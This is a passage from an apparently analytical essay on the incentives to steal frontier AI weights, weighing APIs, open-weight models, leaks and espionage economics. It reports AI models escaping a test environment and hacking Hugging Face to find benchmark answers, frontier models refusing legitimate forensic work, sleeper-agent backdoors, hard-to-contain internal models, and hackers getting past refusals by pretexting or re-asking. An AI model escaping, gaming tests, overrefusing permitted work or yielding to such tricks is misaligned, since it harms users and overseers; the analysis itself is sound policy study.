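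The company could instead keep the stolen model in-house and use it to train the one it sells. If this earned an extra $100 million, the chance of exposure would have to be below 4.5% for the theft to be worthwhile, but the original's owner would have no access to the stolen copy to test it. The model on sale would still show traces of the original, just as a model distilled through the API would. An investigator who found these traces would probably accuse the company of distillation and have no reason to suspect that it had the weights.

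## States that want models they control

A company that puts a stolen model into a product has to let the public use it, so the model's owner can test it for signs of theft. A government that wanted the model for its own soldiers, spies or scientists could keep it on a closed network. Such a government could easily afford the hardware or the API fees, so if it steals the weights, it probably wants something API access can't provide.

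### Secrecy from the developer

An intelligence agency's questions to a model can reveal whom it is watching and what it plans to do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how government-backed hackers used Google's Gemini models in late 2025. A group called UNC6418, which Google has not linked to a particular country, used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing emails to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector, so anyone reading the prompts in time could have warned the targets.

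Other groups also revealed their interests. A Chinese group collected details about people in Pakistan and about separatist organisations in several countries. North Korean hackers who pose as corporate recruiters asked about technical jobs and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies.

Secrecy can be worth far more than the API bill. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operation is worth $50 million to an agency, and using a foreign company's API creates a 20% chance that the company will notice and warn the target. The expected loss is $10 million, as much as RAND's level 4 attackers would spend on a whole operation. Making the API free would not reduce that loss.

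These groups used Gemini anyway, so they either expected to go unnoticed or didn't think the work was sensitive enough to matter. Google could observe only the groups that took the risk, so nobody can tell from its records how many agencies cared more about secrecy and stayed away.

### What UNC6508 did instead

One Chinese-linked group, UNC6508, seems to have found a way to keep its prompts private without stealing a frontier model. The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) describes it as relatively new and little known. Between 2023 and 2025, the group looked for information on subjects such as defence intelligence and military strategy in the Indo-Pacific.

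*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describes how the hackers repeatedly attacked REDCap, a system that researchers use for medical and scientific studies. In one case they installed malware that collected passwords and survived software upgrades. They later used stolen passwords to get into an administrator's account, where they set up email rules that quietly forwarded selected messages to them. Some of the group's intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year.

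In September 2026 Google reported that UNC6508 was also targeting proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. Unpublished research isn't available through an API, so lower API prices would not affect the group's interest in it. However, the targets were not frontier developers, and the research could be code, data or papers as easily as weights. AI may also be only one of many subjects that interest the group.

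Google suspects, but has not confirmed, that UNC6508 was behind the open-weight models it found running in hacked cloud accounts. According to SiliconANGLE, this setup kept the group's prompts away from the monitoring on companies' APIs. But an open-weight model would have been just as private on the Chinese government's own computers. The group probably had a separate reason for using its victims' machines, such as getting free computing power or making its activity look like theirs.

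If Google is right, UNC6508 valued secrecy enough to give up the strongest commercial models, at least for this work. It also found an open-weight model good enough, so its capability gap g was too small to justify stealing a better one. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* quotes Google as saying the group was still researching how to use open models locally. Running a stolen closed model would be harder, though a better-resourced Chinese agency might manage it.

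### Whether states have attacked frontier developers

In its February report, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that during 2025 it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed groups it tracks. It did see frequent attempts to copy models by distillation, but attributed these to private companies and researchers.

Google has a good view of state hacking, but its statement covers only groups it tracks and attacks it noticed. Google also made the statement on 12 February 2026, which was early to judge 2025. If every intrusion took exactly a year to discover, Google would have known by then only about those that began in the first six weeks of 2025, or about 12% of the year's total.

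Google's account had changed by September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that attackers, including state-sponsored espionage groups, increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026. The targeting "went beyond AI labs and frontier AI companies" to organisations that use AI in government, the military and healthcare. This wording implies that frontier companies were also targeted, but not by whom or whether for their weights. The February statement may therefore no longer hold, although no state theft of frontier weights has become public.

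### Work that a commercial model refuses

A military hacking unit may want a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, a Chinese group called UNC795 used Gemini several days a week throughout its attacks to do research and fix code. Gemini refused to help the group create capabilities that broke Google's rules. Another Chinese group, APT31, pretended to be testing security software when it asked for help finding weaknesses in specific US targets.

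Google then used what it learned to strengthen Gemini's refusals and the filters around it. A state that relies on tricking a commercial model therefore helps the developer block the same trick later. If the state had the weights, it could remove the refusals permanently. It could also train the model on secret material it would never upload to a foreign company, such as intercepted messages in a particular dialect.

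Open-weight models offer this freedom too. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, says that the Chinese military already uses American open-source models. A government with strong domestic AI companies can also ask them for a model without refusals, and China's laws give its government considerable power to insist. Avoiding refusals is therefore a reason for China to steal an American model only when no model already available to it can do the job.

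The value of the three parts of control therefore varies within a government. A propaganda office that wants political cartoons may meet few refusals and have little to hide. Google found people from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia using Gemini for such propaganda. A unit that looks for flaws in another country's power grid needs secrecy and a model that won't refuse its requests, and it might also gain a lot from a slightly better model.

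### A supply that nobody can cut off

Google disabled the accounts and other assets of the hacking groups it identified. A state can replace a few accounts, but losing access would do more harm if its armed forces had built a foreign API into their planning or weapons. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide for almost three weeks, so foreign governments know that access can end quickly.

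The danger is greatest in a war, when the developer's government is most likely to cut off the enemy and the enemy's forces most need the model. Suppose that a state puts the chance of such a war at 2% a year, expects to lose access if it happens, and thinks this would cost it $10 billion. Independence from the developer is then worth

0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million a year

These figures are invented, but they show why a general might reject an API that has worked reliably for years. A tax office using the same API could switch to another model after a few bad weeks.

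A developer can also change a model without cutting anyone off. A stolen copy removes this risk because the file stays the same unless the thief alters it, but the thief can't be sure what the file contained when it was stolen. The Cipher Brief mentions experiments in which researchers created "sleeper agent" models, which appeared harmless in tests but behaved maliciously later. The article warns that China might sabotage American systems this way. A Chinese general could have the same worry about a stolen American model, especially since Banerjee has suggested that developers train in secret responses to identify stolen copies. A weaker model built at home might therefore be safer to use in a weapon.

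### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Even a state that can buy a frontier model legally may want more control than the seller offers. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, but the two sides later failed to agree on how the department could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use the technology for all lawful purposes.

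In February 2026 President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal grounds. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and ban its use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

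*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's main reason, which was that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national-security functions. So the department's lawyers persuaded two of three judges that a supplier's power to alter its own model could be a security risk to a paying customer. Neither price nor availability was at issue, since the department already had a contract.

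The case is weaker evidence of how much the military valued control. The California judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, so anger may explain some of what it did. The dispute was also about terms of use, and a contract that allowed all lawful purposes would have given the Pentagon what it was asking for while letting Anthropic keep the weights.

The US government can also look for another American supplier or try to change the law. A foreign rival has no such influence over Anthropic, so if it wants the same freedom, it has to build, download or steal a model. The dispute is good evidence that a state with legal access can still want more control, but not that it would steal to get it.

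### Models that nobody can buy

Some of the most capable models are not for sale. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. OpenAI used another unreleased model to help solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

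The companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Under one proposal, they would offer customers products for fields such as science or enterprise work and keep the most capable models to themselves. Cutting the price of those products would not help someone who wanted one of the withheld models, and even offering that model for sale would not satisfy a state that wanted to use it in secret.

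Stealing a model that its developer has held back can also give the thief a larger lead over users of open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber abilities in October 2026. If developers' internal models were another six months ahead, a thief who got one would be about a year ahead of anyone using an open-weight model. That lead would raise g, and theft is worthwhile when g is greater than T, the cost and risk of the theft.

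T may also rise, because a developer could keep an internal model on fewer machines and let fewer people use it. But this would be difficult if its own researchers relied on the model every day. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

The Cipher Brief argues that internal models could be worth more to China than their direct military uses suggest. A model designed to automate AI research, or to produce training data, could help Chinese developers build the next generation. They could also distil the stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips, which would help them get around US export controls. The article predates many of today's models, but its argument has become stronger as leading companies have used AI for more of their research.

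A shortage of chips would still limit the gain. Suppose that developing a new model takes a laboratory 12 months, of which six are spent on work that AI could do and six on waiting for experiments and training to run. If the stolen model did the first part four times as fast as the laboratory's existing tools, the project would take

6 ÷ 4 + 6 = 7.5 months

Even an infinitely fast researcher could not get this below six months without more chips or better-chosen experiments. The stolen model would also use some of the chips the laboratory needed for training. But 4.5 months is a large saving for a country that is only six or seven months behind, and the laboratory could use the model again on its next project.

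The thief would also inherit the model's problems. People who spoke to Mills said the internal models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. A foreign agency would have to run such a model without the developer's monitoring tools or experience of what had gone wrong. This might deter a cautious government if it knew about the problem and believed it was real.

### Espionage as a substitute for research

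A state that would otherwise have to build a model can save money by stealing one. The best evidence on how much a state can gain by stealing technology comes from East Germany. During the Cold War its security service, the Stasi, gathered technical secrets from companies in West Germany and other Western countries, and a database of what it received survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses that database to estimate that, without the espionage, East Germany's productivity would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's at the end of the Cold War. Productivity here means what an industry produces after allowing for the labour and capital it uses.

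An earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), explains the method in detail. Stasi staff had labelled each item of information with keywords. The economists matched the most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors, which let them assign 151,627 items to sectors. They then compared the amount of information each sector received over three years, relative to its output, with the change in its productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. They allowed for the initial gap, patenting, lasting differences between sectors and events that affected all sectors at once. The gap shrank more, or grew less, in sectors that had received more information.

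This pattern could be misleading if the Stasi sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway, so the economists repeated the analysis in two ways. First, they predicted the flow of information using informants who were already active in 1970, before the Stasi could have known how the industries would later perform. Then they used the loss of information when productive informants stopped reporting, often probably because they had retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave a larger effect than the original analysis. The economists also found no general link between East German spying and West Germany's productivity gap with 18 other countries, which did not receive the stolen information.

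The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2017 version implies that without espionage, West Germany's productivity lead, measured as a ratio, would have been about 6% larger. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* gives 9.5%, and the 2020 figure implies about 15%. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the value of the spying at roughly €10 billion a year, based on the published estimate.

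The spying itself was cheap. At the end of the 1980s the operating budget of the Stasi's whole foreign intelligence branch was 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year. At the unofficial exchange rate of 4.4 to one, that comes to

17.5 + 13.5 × 4.4 ≈ 77 million East German marks

The Stasi put the yearly benefit of its technical espionage at more than 1.5 billion East German marks, about 20 times the budget for that work. Both figures come from former Stasi officials. The budget may leave out salaries, and the agency had an obvious reason to exaggerate the benefit.

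### Which price the Stasi avoided

The East German case concerns the cost of building a technology rather than the price of using it. The Stasi served state companies that wanted to make computers and chemicals themselves. In November 1986, for example, the head of the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip, a request that a discount on finished chips would not have met. In 1988, informants delivered several items, including a sample chip and the technology for making it.

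East Germany also had trouble buying technology legally, because Western countries restricted exports to the communist bloc. Glitz and Meyersson say the country relied more on espionage as the embargo tightened in the 1980s. The number of items arriving each year began to rise in 1979 and reached 15,658 in 1988, compared with an average of 8,624 over the whole period. The increase suggests that lack of legal access was part of the motive, although it began before the embargo tightened under President Reagan.

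The embargo doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, stolen information should have helped most in sectors where East Germany imported least compared with West Germany, and the economists found no evidence that it did. Spying was about as useful in sectors relatively open to trade, presumably because buying a machine doesn't teach the buyer how to make one. A laboratory that can use a frontier model through an API is in a similar position to that buyer.

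The amount of research spending the Stasi saved is less certain. Its internal estimates put the saving at about 75 million East German marks, far less than the 1.5 billion it claimed in yearly benefits, though the two figures may not cover the same years. Most of the claimed benefit may therefore have come from technology that East Germany could not have afforded to develop in time.

Statistical evidence also suggests that spying replaced research. In the 2017 version, a sector filed one fewer patent application over the next three years for roughly every nine extra items of stolen information. Fewer patents mean lower costs at first, but also less experience of inventing. The economists' estimate of the overall gain is positive even after accounting for this effect.

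### Whether a stolen model would pay as well

Electronics is the closest East German parallel to AI, and spying helped there without closing the gap with West Germany. About two-thirds of the 151,627 items concerned office machines, computers and electronics. West German productivity in that sector was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the 1989 figure would have been 6.6 without espionage. In an extract from *Science* published by OODA Loop, Meyersson calls espionage "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for becoming a world leader. In the same extract, the historian Kristie Macrakis calls East Germany's computing effort a fiasco.

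Weights are more attractive to steal than chip designs in two ways. East Germany still had to build a factory after it received the plans for a chip, but a state with suitable computers could use a stolen model within weeks. One successful theft would also give that state the complete product, whereas the Stasi received thousands of items a year and most of the benefit came from a small number that its staff rated very valuable.

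Stolen information helped East German sectors much more when they were already close to the West German level, probably because their engineers knew how to use it. By that reasoning, a stolen model would do more for AI research in China than in North Korea. The difference would be smaller if the two states only wanted to run the model, which takes much less expertise than improving it.

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025), a newer study, is less encouraging for thieves. It covers 164 publicly known cases of espionage against US companies, with China as the beneficiary in 80% of them. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were both about 40% lower than they would otherwise have been. Failed attempts had no such effect, which suggests that the loss of the secrets caused the damage. Yet Chinese exports in the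 affected industries showed no net gain over ten years.

This conflicts with the East German result less than it seems to. Exports are a poor measure of the benefit to a state that uses stolen technology in its own army or laboratories. The study also had to rely on thefts that became public, and a thief identified by the victim may find it harder to sell the results abroad. Still, a large loss to the victim doesn't prove an equal gain to the thief. The same caution applies to the often-quoted totals for what espionage costs the United States each year, such as the $19 billion and nearly $600 billion figures attributed to the FBI.

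Kao and Tadepalli also found that victims lost the most revenue in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology stays useful for longer. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, spend very heavily on research and replace their public models every few months. A single theft could still be very valuable to a state that used the stolen model to help build a successor of its own.

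## Past leaks and open-weight models as a lawful alternative

A government that stole a model would run it in secret, so nobody could see how it used the weights. Three less advanced models have leaked publicly, however, and the people who downloaded them were open about what they did with them. Those people had far less money and skill than the attackers who threaten frontier developers. They can also now get much of what they wanted lawfully, because several companies publish open-weight models that are only a few months behind the frontier.

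### Three models that escaped

NovelAI, a service from the US company Anlatan, launched an anime image generator in October 2022. Within days someone broke into the company's code repositories, and copies of the model appeared on file-sharing networks. This was a theft, though of a small company's model and not a frontier one. Anlatan had made the model by customising Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, so hobbyists could run it at home with free programs written for Stable Diffusion. In a takedown notice to the code-hosting site GitHub, Anlatan accused one user of distributing its model and code for the second time. One of that user's repositories had "lowvram" in its name, which suggests a version for graphics cards with little memory. Hobbyists also blended the leaked model with others, and many later anime models descended from these blends.

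The legal alternatives were a NovelAI subscription, from $10 a month, and a free download of Stable Diffusion, which was worse at anime. NovelAI already let subscribers make adult images, so few people needed the leaked model to escape its rules. Of the past leaks, NovelAI's looks most like music piracy, because the download saved people a monthly fee.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It gave the weights free of charge to researchers whose applications it approved. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts how a user of the anonymous forum 4chan soon posted a link to the whole set. According to ZME Science, no major company's proprietary generative model had leaked before. About a week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which runs the models with each weight squeezed from two bytes to about half a byte.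 The smallest model then takes up

7 billion × 0.5 bytes = 3.5 GB

and fits on an ordinary laptop. Researchers at Stanford University, who had the weights lawfully, trained the same model to follow instructions for less than $600. Hobbyists soon repeated the work on a single gaming graphics card.

Price explains little of the interest in the leaked LLaMA weights. ChatGPT was free, and two days before the leak OpenAI had begun selling API access to the model behind it for $2 per million tokens. That model was better than anything most people could run at home. Other open-weight language models were either weaker than LLaMA or too big for home computers. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that allows most commercial uses, which left hobbyists with little reason to keep using the leaked files.

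The third model appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024 under the name miqu-1-70b. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2. Hobbyists converted it into a form they could train and merged it with other models, often for writing fiction.

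Anyone could already download Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model, and Mistral sold access to a stronger one through its API. The Decoder reported that miqu, the leaked model, matched or beat Mixtral on most tasks in users' first tests. The leak therefore gave people a modest improvement on something they could already run lawfully. One comment in *Ethical issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion about whether to remove the file, defended the leak on principle, as a matter of open access to knowledge.

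### How downloaders differ from thieves

The alterations are the best evidence that some downloaders wanted control, because a person can't merge two models through an API, however cheap it is. But nobody surveyed the downloaders, and many were probably just curious or happy to get a model for free.

Theft is worthwhile only when the capability gap g exceeds T, the cost and risk of stealing. For people who download a file that someone else stole, T is close to zero, so even a slight improvement is worth having. That would explain why people downloaded miqu when Mixtral was nearly as good. The first thief of a frontier model may have to spend millions of dollars and wouldn't do so for a slight improvement.

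The leakers also didn't need the skills to break into a frontier developer. The person who released miqu got the file through a customer of Mistral, and the LLaMA leaker probably got the weights from someone Meta had approved for access. Only the NovelAI thief had to break into a company, and it was a small one.

Downloaders would also struggle to run a modern frontier model. At half a byte per weight, miqu's 70 billion parameters need 35 GB, which fits on two gaming graphics cards with 24 GB each. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Umans struggled to set up, is a 1.56 TB download and would fill 65 such cards. If a closed model of that size leaked, companies with servers could use it, but most of the people who ran LLaMA on a laptop could not. They might do better to wait, because Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the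 frontier's performance within a year.

### Why people choose open-weight models

Use of open-weight models grew quickly in 2026. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports figures from Vercel, a company that passes its customers' requests to many AI models. Open-weight models handled 7% of the tokens Vercel observed in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. Gillin attributes their popularity to choice, flexibility and cost.

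Cost probably matters most to the customers in these figures. Someone who uses an open-weight model through a service like Vercel's sends their requests to another company's computers, just as they would with a closed model, and gives up most of the control that the weights could provide. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8 and placed above it in a public ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

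A survey of developers in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that few insist on control: 79% use open models, 71% use closed ones, and 50% use both. The 29% who use only open models are the most likely to care about having the weights, though many may just be saving money. For many companies, controlling a model means extra work they would rather pay someone else to do. Asked about obstacles to using open models, 27% of developers named the cost of hardware or computing, 23% named the difficulty of deployment, and only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

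Some lawful users need control of the model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps recordings with the communities that supplied them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. AISI also lists private hosting and adaptation to specific tasks among the benefits of open weights, and its researchers need weights for some of their safety work.

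### Why Hugging Face switched models

In July 2026 Hugging Face needed a model that would examine evidence of an attack in which AI agents had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 recorded actions over several days. The agents turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), they were looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark they had been set to solve.

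Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with frontier models through commercial APIs. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours with AI agents instead of the usual days.

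GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's job, with roughly the hacking ability that closed models had offered five months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it and found its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Free API access to a frontier model would not have helped, because a model that refuses a task is useless for that task.

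The refusals seem to have caused the switch, since Hugging Face describes keeping the data in-house as a second benefit. A hosted model with looser rules for investigators might have been enough, so the episode is better evidence of demand for fewer refusals than for the weights themselves. Still, Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack, both to avoid refusals and to keep data in-house.

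### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

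Using a more forgiving test, Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, it recalculates its index many times from random samples of the scores. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model beats it in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average gap rises to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score.

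Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are mostly longer. AISI measured 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) bases its estimate of six to seven months on GLM-5.3.

| Date | Estimate by | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
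| April 2026 | CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter method |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

These figures come from different tests and methods, so they don't show a clear trend. They may also be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder at improving the public scores. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, so public comparisons can't include them.

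A model that is only a few months behind can be much less capable. In July 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. In another test, each model had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The most serious result was being able to run any code they chose, which the best US models achieved for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 achieved for none.

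### When a lead of a few months is worth stealing

A thief gets an advantage over users of open-weight models only until those models catch up. If the lead lasts L months and is worth v per month to the thief, then g is roughly v × L, and theft pays only when

v > T ÷ L

Suppose T is $10 million, the most RAND expects a level 4 attacker to spend on one operation. With a three-month lead, the stolen model must be worth about $3.3 million a month more than an open-weight one. If the lead is six and a half months, as Barry's estimate implies for hacking, the figure falls to about $1.5 million. For a criminal group that spends $1 million, these figures are a tenth as large. The risk of arrest or retaliation would raise all of them.

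For phishing emails v is close to zero, and even some skilled hacking no longer needs a frontier model. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code some time before users receive them. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 used such fixes to work out attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Open-weight models also do little to prevent misuse. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusal by asking again. Criminals may therefore not need to retrain an open-weight model to make it comply.

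If Google's suspicion is right, the UNC6508 hackers also made do with open-weight models. An intelligence agency that wants to find unknown flaws before anyone else is the most likely to value a lead at more than $1.5 million a month. Open-weight models therefore seem able to meet most of the demand for control, except from the few groups that highly value a small lead, including some of the attackers best able to steal weights.

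### What could widen the gap

Most of the popular open-weight models come from China. OpenRouter, another service that passes requests to many models, ranks them by use. Mozilla found that eight of the top ten in August 2026 had open weights and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could slow those companies down. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in such data centres abroad without importing them.

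*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources on what this could mean for Moonshot. They say it expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. Because the gap grows steadily between releases, its average is

gap at release + half the time between releases

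If Moonshot starts two months behind and publishes a major model every six months, the average gap is 2 + 3 = 5 months. With a year between releases, the average is 2 + 6 = 8 months, and the gap reaches 14 months just before each release. This assumes that nobody else publishes a better model in the meantime and that Moonshot releases no smaller updates like K3.1, so the real effect would probably be milder. The effect would also depend on how many licences the US government grants.

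Raschka places Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, 177 days behind the frontier. Without Chinese open-weight models, the gap between open-weight models and the frontier would therefore be about six months today instead of three. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open models in 2026 but decided against it.

Developers could also choose to release fewer open-weight models. DeepSeek released a policy paper on withholding its riskiest models and then withdrew the paper, which leaves its intentions unclear. If several companies withheld only the models that were best at hacking or biology, the overall gap between open and closed models might hardly change, but the gap in dangerous abilities would grow, making closed models more rewarding to steal.

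### Zuckerberg's case for publishing

In the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the threat of theft as a reason to release models openly. He argued that keeping US models closed, as some people wanted, would not stop China from using them, because America's adversaries are good at espionage, models fit on a thumb drive and most technology companies are poorly placed to stop a theft. He wrote that a few large companies and hostile states would then have the best models, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would not.

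The first part of this argument is plausible. The 2026 security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that a determined state could break in. But there is still no confirmed theft of a frontier model, and a state that stole one would have to steal again within months to keep up. Publishing each new model would let that state keep up without stealing.

The main objection to publishing weights is that it gives everyone what a theft would give only to the thief. AISI points out that once a developer releases weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and share copies, and the developer can never withdraw the weights.

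The disagreement can be written as a comparison. Let q₁ be the chance that a hostile state steals a closed model, and q₂ the chance that the model leaks to everyone. Let H₁ be the harm the state could do with it and H₂ the harm everyone else could do. Publishing makes both kinds of access certain, so its benefits B outweigh the added harm only when

B > (1 − q₁)H₁ + (1 − q₂)H₂

If H₁ is 100, H₂ is 50, q₁ is 80% and q₂ is 5% (all invented values), the benefits of publication must exceed 20 + 47.5 = 67.5. If Zuckerberg is right and theft by a state is certain, the first term falls to zero, but the benefits must still exceed 47.5 because the argument from espionage doesn't apply to the second term.

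For a model like LLaMA, H₂ was small and the benefits could easily exceed it. The case is much harder for models that can break into company networks. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that open models help defenders, since a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls that overstated because attackers adapt faster. A hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Meta itself has become less consistent about openness. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, as available only through an API.

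Keeping a model closed may only delay the harm, since open-weight models have so far reached similar abilities within months. AISI values the delay because defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix weaknesses. By the latest estimates for hacking ability, defenders have about half a year.

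## Matching remedies to motives

A developer that keeps a model closed gains those months only if nobody steals the weights in the meantime. Would-be thieves prefer legal access when p < c − k, where p is the legal price, c is the full cost of stealing and running the model, and k is what control is worth to them. The developer can lower p, legally offer some of the control they want, or raise c by improving security and increasing the risk of punishment. These measures differ greatly in cost and work on different people.

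### Lower prices and wider sales

A price cut can change someone's choice only if, for them, c is greater than k. In practice, this mostly means people who buy stolen accounts, since few people could save money by running stolen weights. The cut also reduces the developer's revenue from all its other customers.

Cutting only selected prices costs less. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the base price but charged 75% less for input that Claude had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). At Fable 5.2's prices, an AI agent's request with 100,000 tokens of input, 90% of them reused, and 1,000 tokens of output costs about 14 cents. It would cost about 19 cents if reused input were four times as expensive. Heavy users of agents gain most from this discount, and they also come closest to saving money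 with a stolen copy.

If price cuts reduce demand for stolen accounts, underground sales and prices should both have started to fall after Fable 5.2's cut in November. A fall in sales alone might only mean that developers had cancelled more accounts.

For people the developer refuses to serve, the price p is in effect infinite, and opening sales to them would lower it to the list price. This would win over some transfer-station customers, but it would give up whatever protection the ban provides against distillation. If transfer stations still kept most of their customers after sales opened, the remedy would have failed.

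Restricting access can make stealing the weights relatively more attractive. Anthropic itself warns of this in its risk report, as summarised in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Tighter customer checks, limits on private use and defences against distillation all make it harder to use the model freely without stealing it.

### Accounts that offer some of the control

A legal service, like a stolen account, can provide part of the control value. If it provides a share a, it beats theft when

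p < c − (1 − a)k

An intelligence agency with k = 500 and c = 200 would prefer theft to even a free service unless the service provided more than 60% of the control it wants. A company with k = 150 and c = 100 would pay 25 for a service that provided a little over half of the control it wants. Partial control can therefore be enough for a company but not for an intelligence agency.

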